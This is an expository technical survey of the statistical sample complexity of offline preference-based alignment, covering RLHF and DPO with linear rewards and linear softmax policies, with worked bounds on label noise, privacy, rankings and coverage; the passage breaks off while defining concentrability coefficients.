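# Sample complexity of offline preference-based alignment with linear rewards and linear softmax policies

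## Learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on human judgements about its responses. Annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to favour responses of the preferred kind. In the offline version, the annotators finish before training starts, so the data are a fixed list of $n$ triples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a short apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy.

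A developer planning such a project needs to know how many comparisons to collect. Experiments give this number for only one task at a time. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained models to control the sentiment of film reviews. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and compared every pair within each set of four, for a total of 150,000 comparisons. An automatic sentiment classifier labelled them, so they cost almost nothing. Human labels cost more, and a developer paying for them would want to calculate the number needed in advance from properties of the task.

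Theorists first derived sample complexity bounds for models that are linear in known features. Fitting a linear model to comparisons is logistic regression, a convex problem with a long statistical literature, and the feature dimension is the number of parameters to estimate. Much of this no longer holds without linearity. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), the training loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common offline method, is strongly convex when scores are linear, but in general the matrix of second derivatives gains an extra term and the loss is non-convex. The linear case includes the tabular one, in which every prompt-response pair has its own parameter, because each pair can have its own indicator feature. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, assume linearity for the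 sake of the analysis and believe that their results could serve as benchmarks for more general models, although their theorems do not establish this.

### Prompts, responses and rewards

A language model writes a response token by token, but most of the theory treats the whole response as one action in a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. A prompt $x$ arrives from a distribution $\rho$, the language model picks a response $y$ with probability $\pi(y|x)$, and the response earns a reward $r^*(x,y)$. The distribution $\pi$ is called the policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, justify the single step by pointing to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human rankings, for which labellers ranked responses based only on the current prompt.

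Nobody observes $r^*$. The Bradley-Terry model connects it to the labels: the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ is the logistic function of their reward difference,

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each get half the votes. If the rewards differ by 1, the better response gets 73% of the votes, and if they differ by 3, it gets 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from a model of a noisy judge who perceives each reward plus an independent random error and picks the response with the larger sum. If the errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. The model therefore accounts for disagreement between annotators, and a label on two nearly equal responses gives little information about which is better.

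The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding any quantity $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the reward therefore leaves every preference probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal $f$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity does not change the optimal policy for the training objective they study.

A linear reward has the form

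$$r_\omega(x,y) = \omega^\top \phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known feature vector of dimension $d_R$ and $\omega$ is the unknown parameter. The features might be the activations of a pretrained network just before its last layer. Zhu and colleagues have this picture in mind and are open about the simplification: InstructGPT's reward training could also change the features, whereas their analysis freezes them and fits the last layer only. 

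The matching assumption on the policy side is a linear softmax policy, which many papers call log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \psi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta^\top \psi(x,y'))}.$$

Here $\psi$ is a second known feature vector, of dimension $d_P$. A response whose score $\theta^\top\psi$ exceeds another's by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) keep $\phi$ and $\psi$ separate because a reward may depend on far fewer features than a policy needs. They also cap the length of every feature vector at 1 and the lengths of $\omega$ and $\theta$ at constants $F$ and $B$. Such caps are common in the literature, and the constants in the bounds depend on them.

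### The two training objectives

The older route from comparisons to a policy has two stages, and most authors call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin by fitting a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l)\big),$$

where $y_i^w$ is the preferred and $y_i^l$ the rejected response. For a linear reward this is a logistic regression of the labels on the feature differences $\phi(x_i,y_i^w) - \phi(x_i,y_i^l)$. They then look for the policy that solves

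$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually one already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. Its weight $\beta$ determines how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

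This maximisation has an exact solution. For a single prompt and any reward $r$, one can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

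$$\pi^*_\beta(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

At this prompt, the objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is nonnegative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*_\beta$. So $\pi^*_\beta$ is the unique maximiser.

To illustrate the effect of $\beta$, suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The first has reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and the second has reference probability 0.1 and reward 1. The optimal policy gives the second response a probability of only 0.23 at $\beta = 1$, but above 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

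For a real language model the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, which makes the formula impractical to use directly. The two-stage method therefore searches for the optimum by reinforcement learning, typically with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO takes another way out. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms of the closed form and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

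The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. A Bradley-Terry probability involves the reward of one response minus the reward of another to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies, and maximum likelihood now applies to the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^w|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w|x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^l|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l|x_i)}\Big).$$

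DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also show that if the policy class is unrestricted and the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. For a restricted class, such as linear softmax policies, this result needs a separate argument.

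### DPO as logistic regression

For a linear softmax policy a further cancellation takes place. The logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is $\theta^\top\psi(x,y)$ minus the log of the softmax denominator, and the denominator is the same for both responses to a prompt. Write $\Delta\psi_i = \psi(x_i,y_i^w) - \psi(x_i,y_i^l)$ for the feature difference in the $i$-th comparison. The argument of $\sigma$ in the DPO loss becomes

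$$\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta\psi_i - \beta J_i, \qquad J_i = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^w|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^l|x_i)}.$$

This is a logistic regression with a known offset, a term that the analyst computes beforehand and does not estimate. (The version that Nika and colleagues print lacks the factor $\beta$ in front of $J_i$; the algebra requires it.)

If the reference policy is itself a linear softmax policy with parameter $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the offset folds into the coefficients, since $J_i = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}^\top\Delta\psi_i$. The regression is then an ordinary one with coefficient vector

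$$w = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

a reduction that Zhou and colleagues make the basis of their analysis. One estimates $w$ from the comparisons and recovers the policy as $\hat\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \hat w/\beta$. The division by $\beta$ deserves attention. An error in $w$ turns into an error $1/\beta$ times as large in $\theta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy parameter is ten times less precise than the regression coefficient. How much reward this costs depends on the measure of success.

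The reduction also shows that DPO and the two-stage method return the same policy when the reward and the policy use the same features, the norm caps do not bind, and the regression has a unique solution. Fitting the reward and fitting $w$ are then the same regression on the same data, so $\hat\omega = \hat w$. Putting $\hat\omega$ into the closed form gives a linear softmax policy with parameter $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \hat\omega/\beta$, which is the DPO solution. Any real difference between the methods in the linear setting must come from unequal feature sets, from the caps, or from an addition such as pessimism, which means judging a policy by its lowest plausible value given the data.

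With unequal feature sets, one has to check that the policy DPO is trying to find lies in the class at all. Under a linear reward and a linear softmax reference policy, the closed form reads

$$\pi^*_\beta(y|x) \propto \exp\big(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}^\top\psi(x,y) + \omega^\top\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The exponent contains reward features as well as policy features. If every reward feature is a linear combination of policy features, so that $\phi(x,y) = M\psi(x,y)$ for some matrix $M$, the reward features disappear from the expression and the optimum is a linear softmax policy with parameter

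$$\theta^* = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \tfrac{1}{\beta}M^\top\omega.$$

Nika and colleagues prove their DPO guarantee under a condition of this kind. The condition can fail if, for example, the policy features record only length and tone but annotators also reward accuracy. Two responses of the same length and tone then have equal probability under every $\theta$, however many comparisons favour the accurate one. The formula for $\theta^*$ also requires that $\beta$ not be too small. The distance between $\theta^*$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ grows in proportion to $1/\beta$, so for a small enough $\beta$, $\theta^*$ lies outside the ball of radius $B$ to which the theorems restrict $\theta$. Realisability means that the true reward or the optimal policy lies in the class being fitted.

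### Measuring success and reading a rate

The value of a policy is its expected true reward, $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$. The suboptimality gap of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$V(\pi^\dagger) - V(\hat\pi),$$

where $\pi^\dagger$ is a comparison policy. Zhu and colleagues take the best possible policy for $\pi^\dagger$. In their analysis of RLHF, Zhou and colleagues allow any comparison policy, which is useful when the data contain good responses but not the best ones. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.1 means that the learned policy gives up a tenth of the scale on average.

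Neither training objective aims at this quantity directly, since both include the KL penalty. The regularised gap counts the penalty: it is the largest attainable value of reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, less the value that $\hat\pi$ attains. The derivation of the closed form, applied to the true reward, turns it into a single expression,

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta),$$

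averaged over prompts. The two gaps can be far apart. In the two-response case at $\beta = 1$, the optimal regularised policy has a regularised gap of zero. Its expected reward is 0.23, though, and a policy that always picks the better response earns 1, so its suboptimality gap is 0.77. A bound on the regularised gap and a bound on the suboptimality gap are claims about different things, even where both papers write "suboptimality" above the formula.

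Sample complexity is the number of comparisons sufficient to make the gap at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, require an $\varepsilon$-accurate policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value from every starting state. The alignment papers instead average the gap over prompts. This requirement is weaker because a policy can meet it and still do badly on rare prompts.

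Most theorems state the error for a given $n$, and the reader has to turn the statement around. Take an error of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the feature dimension. Setting it equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving gives $n = d/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that makes 10,000 comparisons before constants. Doubling the dimension doubles the requirement, while halving the tolerated error quadruples it. Other rates lead to very different bills:

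| Error bound | Comparisons needed | $d=100$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $d=100$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d/n$ | $d/\varepsilon$ | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| $\sqrt{d/n}$ | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| $(d/n)^{1/4}$ | $d/\varepsilon^4$ | 1,000,000 | 16,000,000 |

This is why theorists work hard to improve an exponent. Zhou and colleagues studied a variant of DPO trained on labels flipped at random with a known probability. They improved its guarantee from order $n^{-1/4}$ to order $n^{-1/2}$ with a better proof for the same algorithm.

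Requiring a guarantee to hold with high probability usually takes few extra comparisons. Zhu and colleagues obtain a gap of order $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/n}$ for a pessimistic method under a coverage assumption (an assumption about which responses the data contain), where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. At a dimension of 100, requiring 99% confidence adds 4.6 to $d$ and raises the number of comparisons needed from 10,000 to about 10,460.

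The notation $O(\cdot)$ marks an upper bound up to a constant factor, $\Omega(\cdot)$ a lower bound, and $\Theta(\cdot)$ matching upper and lower bounds; a tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are omitted too. In preference learning, the hidden constant typically grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and it may also include a factor for poor coverage. The figure of 10,000 is therefore useful for comparing methods or seeing how the number of comparisons grows with $d$, but it is a poor guide to how many labels to buy. The theorems also assume independent comparisons, while the six pairs that Rafailov and colleagues drew from each set of four continuations share responses, so their 150,000 comparisons would not count as 150,000 in such a formula.

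### What "PPO" and "offline" mean in the theorems

In practice, PPO is an iterative algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the learned reward minus the KL penalty, and adjusts the network by small gradient steps. It can stop early, oscillate or settle on a poor solution. The theorems on the two-stage method don't model any of this. Nika and colleagues assume an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that returns the exact minimiser of the reward-fitting loss and then the exact maximiser of the regularised objective for that fixed reward. Zhu and colleagues also drop the KL penalty, so their basic policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Comparisons of "PPO" with DPO in this literature therefore concern exact optimisation of a fixed learned reward.

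Nika and colleagues relax the oracle assumption in part of their paper. They show that the optimisation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, both for gradient descent on the reward and for a version of the natural policy gradient on the policy. The policy gradient method is related to PPO for linear softmax policies, so the result lends some support to treating optimisation as a solved subproblem in the linear setting, but it does not directly apply to PPO with a neural network.

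*RLHF Workflow* (2024) defines "offline" learning as learning without further queries to the source of preferences during training, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the word in the same sense. Both definitions allow the model to generate new responses. The two-stage method does this during training, sampling responses from the policy and scoring them with the learned reward. Standard DPO uses only the responses in the data set. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) combines the two approaches by applying the DPO loss to the fixed comparisons and estimating the KL penalty on unlabelled samples from the current policy. In all three cases, $n$ counts only labelled comparisons, not the responses the model generates.

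It is less clear whether unlabelled samples can make up for missing labels. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* hypothesises that a reward model generalises better than a policy from the same number of comparisons. If so, the reward model's scores on new responses would carry information that DPO does not use. In the linear setting, this advantage cannot arise when the features are shared, the fit is unique and no caps bind, because the exact two-stage solution is then the same as the DPO solution. The additional samples help only to compute a policy that the comparisons have already determined.

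## How precisely comparisons determine a linear reward

In the linear setting, the two-stage method and DPO both depend on a logistic regression of labels on feature differences. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of this regression when it estimates the reward. To state their result, put the two responses of each comparison in an order fixed before anyone labels them. Write $\Delta\phi_i$ for the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let

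$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top$$

be the covariance matrix of the observed differences. It defines a weighted length, $\|v\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}$. Let $\hat\omega$ be the maximum-likelihood estimate among parameters of length at most $F$, and $\omega^*$ the true parameter. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\omega - \omega^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda F^2}.$$

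Here $d$ is the reward dimension $d_R$, $C$ is a universal constant, and $\gamma$ measures the curvature of the loss. The small positive number $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible. If $\Sigma$ is already invertible, one can set $\lambda = 0$, and the error is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. Otherwise a $\lambda$ proportional to $1/n$ preserves the rate.

Only the labels are random in this statement, so the bound holds for any list of compared pairs. It holds even for a badly chosen list because a bad choice changes $\Sigma$, and therefore what the left-hand side measures.

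### The proof

Take $\lambda = 0$ and an invertible $\Sigma$ for simplicity. Let $\ell(\omega)$ be the average logistic loss, $t_i$ the label (1 if the annotator prefers the first response, 0 otherwise) and $p_i$ its true Bradley-Terry probability. The gradient of the loss at the true parameter is

$$\nabla\ell(\omega^*) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (t_i - p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i.$$

Each $t_i - p_i$ has mean zero, so this gradient is pure noise. Its size in the norm weighted by $\Sigma^{-1}$ is easy to compute. The labels are independent, so the cross terms vanish on average, and the expected square is

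$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\phi_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot nd = \frac{d}{n}.$$

The inequality holds because $p_i(1-p_i)\le 1$ and the quadratic forms sum to $nd$, which is why the bound depends on the dimension. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms turns the bound on the average into one that holds with probability $1-\delta$, with an extra $\log(1/\delta)/n$ term.

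The loss also has to curve upwards, or a small gradient would be compatible with a distant minimum. Its matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2\ell(\omega) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\omega^\top\Delta\phi_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top.$$

If $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $\sigma'$ can take here, the curvature in any direction is at least $\gamma$ times that of $\Sigma$.

Now write $h = \hat\omega - \omega^*$. Since $\hat\omega$ minimises the loss, $\ell(\hat\omega) \le \ell(\omega^*)$. Expanding the loss around $\omega^*$ gives

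$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|h\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; -\nabla\ell(\omega^*)^\top h \;\le\; \|\nabla\ell(\omega^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|h\|_\Sigma.$$

Dividing by $\|h\|_\Sigma$ bounds the error by $2/\gamma$ times the gradient noise, which is the theorem up to constants. If the optimiser stops slightly short of the minimum, the bound gains a term that depends on the gap between the loss it reached and the minimum loss.

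The cap $F$ keeps $\gamma$ above zero and guarantees that an estimate exists. Without a cap, the loss has no minimum when some parameter ranks every compared pair as the annotators did, because scaling that parameter up always lowers the loss. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, study when such a parameter exists for random data and find that this depends on the dimension and the signal strength.

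### What the weighted norm measures

Written out, the squared error is

$$\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_\Sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big((\hat\omega-\omega^*)^\top\Delta\phi_i\big)^2.$$

This is the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences over the pairs annotators compared. It may imply very little about the error on other pairs.

Suppose a reward has two features, accuracy and politeness, each with true weight 1. A developer has 10,000 comparisons. In 9,900 of them, the responses differ only by one unit of accuracy, and in the other 100, they differ only by one unit of politeness. The covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0.01. The usual large-sample formula for logistic regression gives a standard error of 0.023 for the accuracy weight and 0.23 for the politeness weight.

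The politeness error is about ten times as large as the accuracy error, but the weighted norm gives its square only about a hundredth of the weight, so each feature contributes about 0.0005 to the expected squared error in that norm. With $d$ features, each direction also contributes a similar amount however rarely it occurs in the data, which is why the bound contains $d$ and no measure of coverage. Another 10,000 comparisons about accuracy would lower the weighted error but leave the politeness weight as uncertain as before, whereas 300 more about politeness would halve its standard error. Zhu and colleagues point out that developers who can still choose what to label should look for pairs whose feature differences are least covered by the existing data.

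If no comparisons involve politeness, the entry 0.01 becomes 0. The bound on $\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_\Sigma$ then holds whatever the politeness weight is. This can harm the trained policy only if the policy has to choose between responses that differ in politeness.

Some directions in weight space can go unmeasured without harm, because a part of the reward that depends only on the prompt affects neither the labels nor the ranking of responses. In the tabular case with a single prompt, for example, raising all weights by the same amount has no effect on either. Zhu and colleagues remove this freedom by requiring the weights to sum to zero. The weights can then be identified if the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through a chain of others. If the responses fall into two groups that no comparison links, the data cannot determine the difference in reward between the groups.

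With general features, requiring the weights to sum to zero restricts the possible rewards, so it is not just a convention. It rules out the example above, where both weights are 1, and with a single feature it forces the reward to be zero everywhere. The proof of the error bound does not use this condition, so the bound holds without it.

### The curvature constant

The derivative of the logistic function is

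$$\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big) = \frac{1}{2+e^z+e^{-z}}.$$

It is largest, at 1/4, when the responses have equal rewards, and falls off exponentially as they move apart. Feature vectors of length at most 1 can differ by a vector of length 2, so the reward difference can reach $2F$, and

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{2F}+e^{-2F}}.$$

(The lemma of Zhu and colleagues has $F$ in the exponents where their proof derives $2F$.) The number of comparisons in the bound grows with $1/\gamma^2$:

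| $F$ | Most lopsided preference | $1/\gamma$ | $1/\gamma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 57 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 405 | 164,000 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

For $d = 100$ and a weighted error of 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 comparisons without this factor and almost five trillion with it at $F = 5$. Nobody has collected a data set that large. Lopsided preferences are common in practice, for instance when a question has one correct answer.

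Part of this multiplier comes from the proof, which takes the label noise at its largest and the curvature at its smallest. In a logistic model these are the same quantity, because the variance of a label is $p(1-p)$, which equals $\sigma'$ at the true reward difference. A pair that gives little curvature therefore gives little noise. Zhu and colleagues also state the large-sample distribution of the estimate. Its variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, which for pairs is the curvature at the true parameter. This implies a squared error of at most about $d/(\gamma n)$ once $n$ is large enough. At $F = 5$ the multiplier drops from 485 million to 22,000.

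The remaining factor can reflect a real limit of the data. If one response has a reward 10 higher than another, it loses about once in 22,000 comparisons. It will probably win all of 1,000 such comparisons, so no estimator can use them to distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 15.

How often this happens depends on which pairs are in the data. Estimating the difference of 10 with a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 labels from direct comparisons. If the data instead include nine responses in between, spaced one unit apart, and compare only neighbours, the same large-sample formula gives about 510 labels, spread evenly over the ten links, because each link is easy to measure. The number of labels needed grows exponentially with the range of the rewards for direct comparisons, but only as the square of the range for a chain. Zhu and colleagues' lower bound does not establish how many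 labels are needed at large ranges, because its hard cases have parameters of length at most 1.

Most recent work on this factor is about online learning, in which the learner keeps requesting labels on new responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential to the conversion of preferences into rewards, which divides any error in a preference probability by $\sigma'$. They argue that this is a real weakness of earlier algorithms. Several of these algorithms compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. As the policy improves, its response wins nearly every time, even when it is still far from the best one, so the label provides little information.

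Their algorithm trains in intervals and takes the second response from the previous interval's policy, so the opponent improves along with the learner. The central lemma shows why this helps. As long as a response is at most one unit of reward better than its opponent, its shortfall in reward against the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. This replaces the exponential factor with a linear one, so the number of comparisons is polynomial in $R_{\max}$, which earlier researchers had conjectured was impossible. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also avoids the exponential factor, by optimising regret in preferences instead of rewards.

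A developer cannot change which responses were compared once the data set is fixed, so useful pairs have to be chosen during collection. Comparisons between responses of similar quality determine rewards more precisely than comparisons with an obvious winner. When responses vary widely in quality, the data set also needs responses of intermediate quality to compare them with.

Precision also depends on how error is measured. Chardon and colleagues judge the estimate by its logistic risk, the expected log loss on a new comparison. Confusing a reward difference of 10 with one of 15 hardly changes this loss, since either makes the same winner almost certain. Low log loss on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has the sizes of large reward differences right. In large samples the excess risk is about $d/(2n)$ for any $F$. At realistic sample sizes the signal strength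 still matters, and they give sharp guarantees for this regime when the features are Gaussian. With binary features, they find that performance depends strongly on the direction of the true parameter.

### Rankings of several responses

Annotators often rank $K$ responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case. It draws the top response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then fills each later rank by the same rule from the responses that remain. Zhu and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a linear reward to $n$ such rankings. One maximises the likelihood of the rankings. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and fits them as if they were separate comparisons.

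The full-likelihood estimate and the estimate from splitting rankings into pairs both converge at the rate $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ in a norm weighted by all the pairs. Splitting works because under Plackett-Luce the order of any two responses follows the Bradley-Terry model. In large samples, the full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance, because splitting ignores the dependence among pairs from one ranking. The bound for the full likelihood has an additional factor of $K^2$, but Zhu and colleagues think that this factor comes from a loose analysis, and the large-sample result supports them.

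They checked this in a simulation with random three-dimensional features and parameters, using between 10 and 500 rankings of 4 or 9 responses each. Both errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at $K = 9$.

The size of the advantage is easy to work out when all responses are equally good and each has its own indicator feature. The table converts one ranking into the number of independent comparisons that would give the same large-sample precision:

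| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth with full likelihood | Worth after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting rankings into pairs therefore loses about 6% of the information at $K = 4$ and 12% at $K = 9$. Counting the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as 36 independent comparisons when planning a data set would be a more serious mistake. Nine items are also more than annotators can comfortably rank; Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of at most seven.

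### Flipped and private labels

Real labels contain errors that the Bradley-Terry model does not describe. Suppose each label flips with probability $q$, independently of everything else. An ordinary fit then underestimates large reward differences, even with unlimited data. At $q = 0.1$, a response that every annotator prefers wins only 90% of its recorded comparisons, and a fit to that pair alone gives a reward difference of $\log 9$, about 2.2.

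If $q$ is known, a small change to the loss removes the bias. Zhou and colleagues replace each recorded label $z_i$ in the logistic loss by

$$\frac{z_i - q}{1-2q},$$

which equals the true label on average. The label enters the loss linearly, so the curvature stays the same. The noise in the gradient grows, because the corrected labels lie $1/(1-2q)$ apart where the original ones lie 1 apart. The error bound grows by the same factor,

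$$\frac{1}{1-2q}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

and the number of comparisons by its square. Flipping 10% of the labels multiplies the requirement by 1.6, and flipping 40% multiplies it by 25. The exponent of $n$ does not change.

Known flip rates arise when developers protect the privacy of annotators. A choice between financial plans, for example, can reveal how much risk a person would take. Randomised response flips each label with a known probability $q$ before the annotator submits it, so nobody else can be sure what that person chose. Local differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}$ requires that changing the true label alter the probability of any report by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}}$, and the flip rate $q = 1/(1+e^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{priv}}})$ achieves this. At $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{priv}} = 1$, 27% of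 the labels flip and the developer needs 4.7 times as many labels to reach the same error. Zhou and colleagues report that the factor by which privacy increases the error matches a known lower bound, so a better estimator could not avoid it.

Malicious label changes are worse than random ones. Zhou and colleagues also consider an adversary who inspects the data and rewrites a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels. This adds a term of order $\sqrt{\alpha}/\gamma$ to the error, and more data do not reduce it. With 1% of labels corrupted, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is 0.1. If the adversary acts after the privacy step, the term is also multiplied by $1/(1-2q)$, since the correction magnifies false labels along with true ones. The square root may be pessimistic, because Zhou and colleagues prove a bias proportional to $\alpha$ when the feature differences cover every direction, and the known lower bound is also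 linear in $\alpha$.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposed rDPO, which corrects DPO for random flips. According to Zhou and colleagues, rDPO is equivalent to the corrected loss above when the policy is a linear softmax. Their improved guarantee for it, of order $n^{-1/2}$, matches the rate without noise. The curvature constant in the DPO bound depends exponentially on $\beta B$, where $B$ caps the length of the policy parameter. $B$ must be large enough for the class to contain the optimal policy. With shared features, this requires $\beta B$ to be at least half the length of $\omega^*$, however small $\beta$ is, so a wide range of rewards weakens the DPO bound too.

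Zhou and colleagues also tested rDPO on GPT2-large, a neural network, using 1,697 synthetic preferences between risky and cautious financial advice. Another language model judged the answers. With private labels, rDPO beat standard DPO, as the theory suggests. It also beat DPO when privacy was not required but the experimenters still flipped labels. The linear analysis gives no reason to expect this, because random flips only add noise in the linear setting. Zhou and colleagues compare the effect to label smoothing, which improves some neural classifiers by making their training labels less certain.

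## Coverage and the concentrability coefficients

A reward estimate that is accurate on the compared pairs can be very inaccurate on the responses a trained policy is likely to produce. Coverage coefficients measure how well accuracy on the data carries over to a given policy. Many guarantees multiply the regression error by such a coefficient. If that error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, a policy with twice the coefficient needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Papers use several coefficients, sometimes under the same name or letter, and for the same policy one can be infinite while another is small.

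### Density ratios

Let $\mu(y|x)$ be the probability with which the data contain response $y$ to prompt $x$. If developers sample the responses from the starting model, $\mu$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The simplest concentrability coefficient is the largest density ratio between a policy and the data,

$$C_\infty(\pi) = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}.$$

It is 1 when the policy matches the data, and infinite when the policy can give a response that the data never contain. A single rare response can make it very large, even if the policy hardly ever gives that response. The average ratio is more forgiving:

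$$C_1(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right].$$

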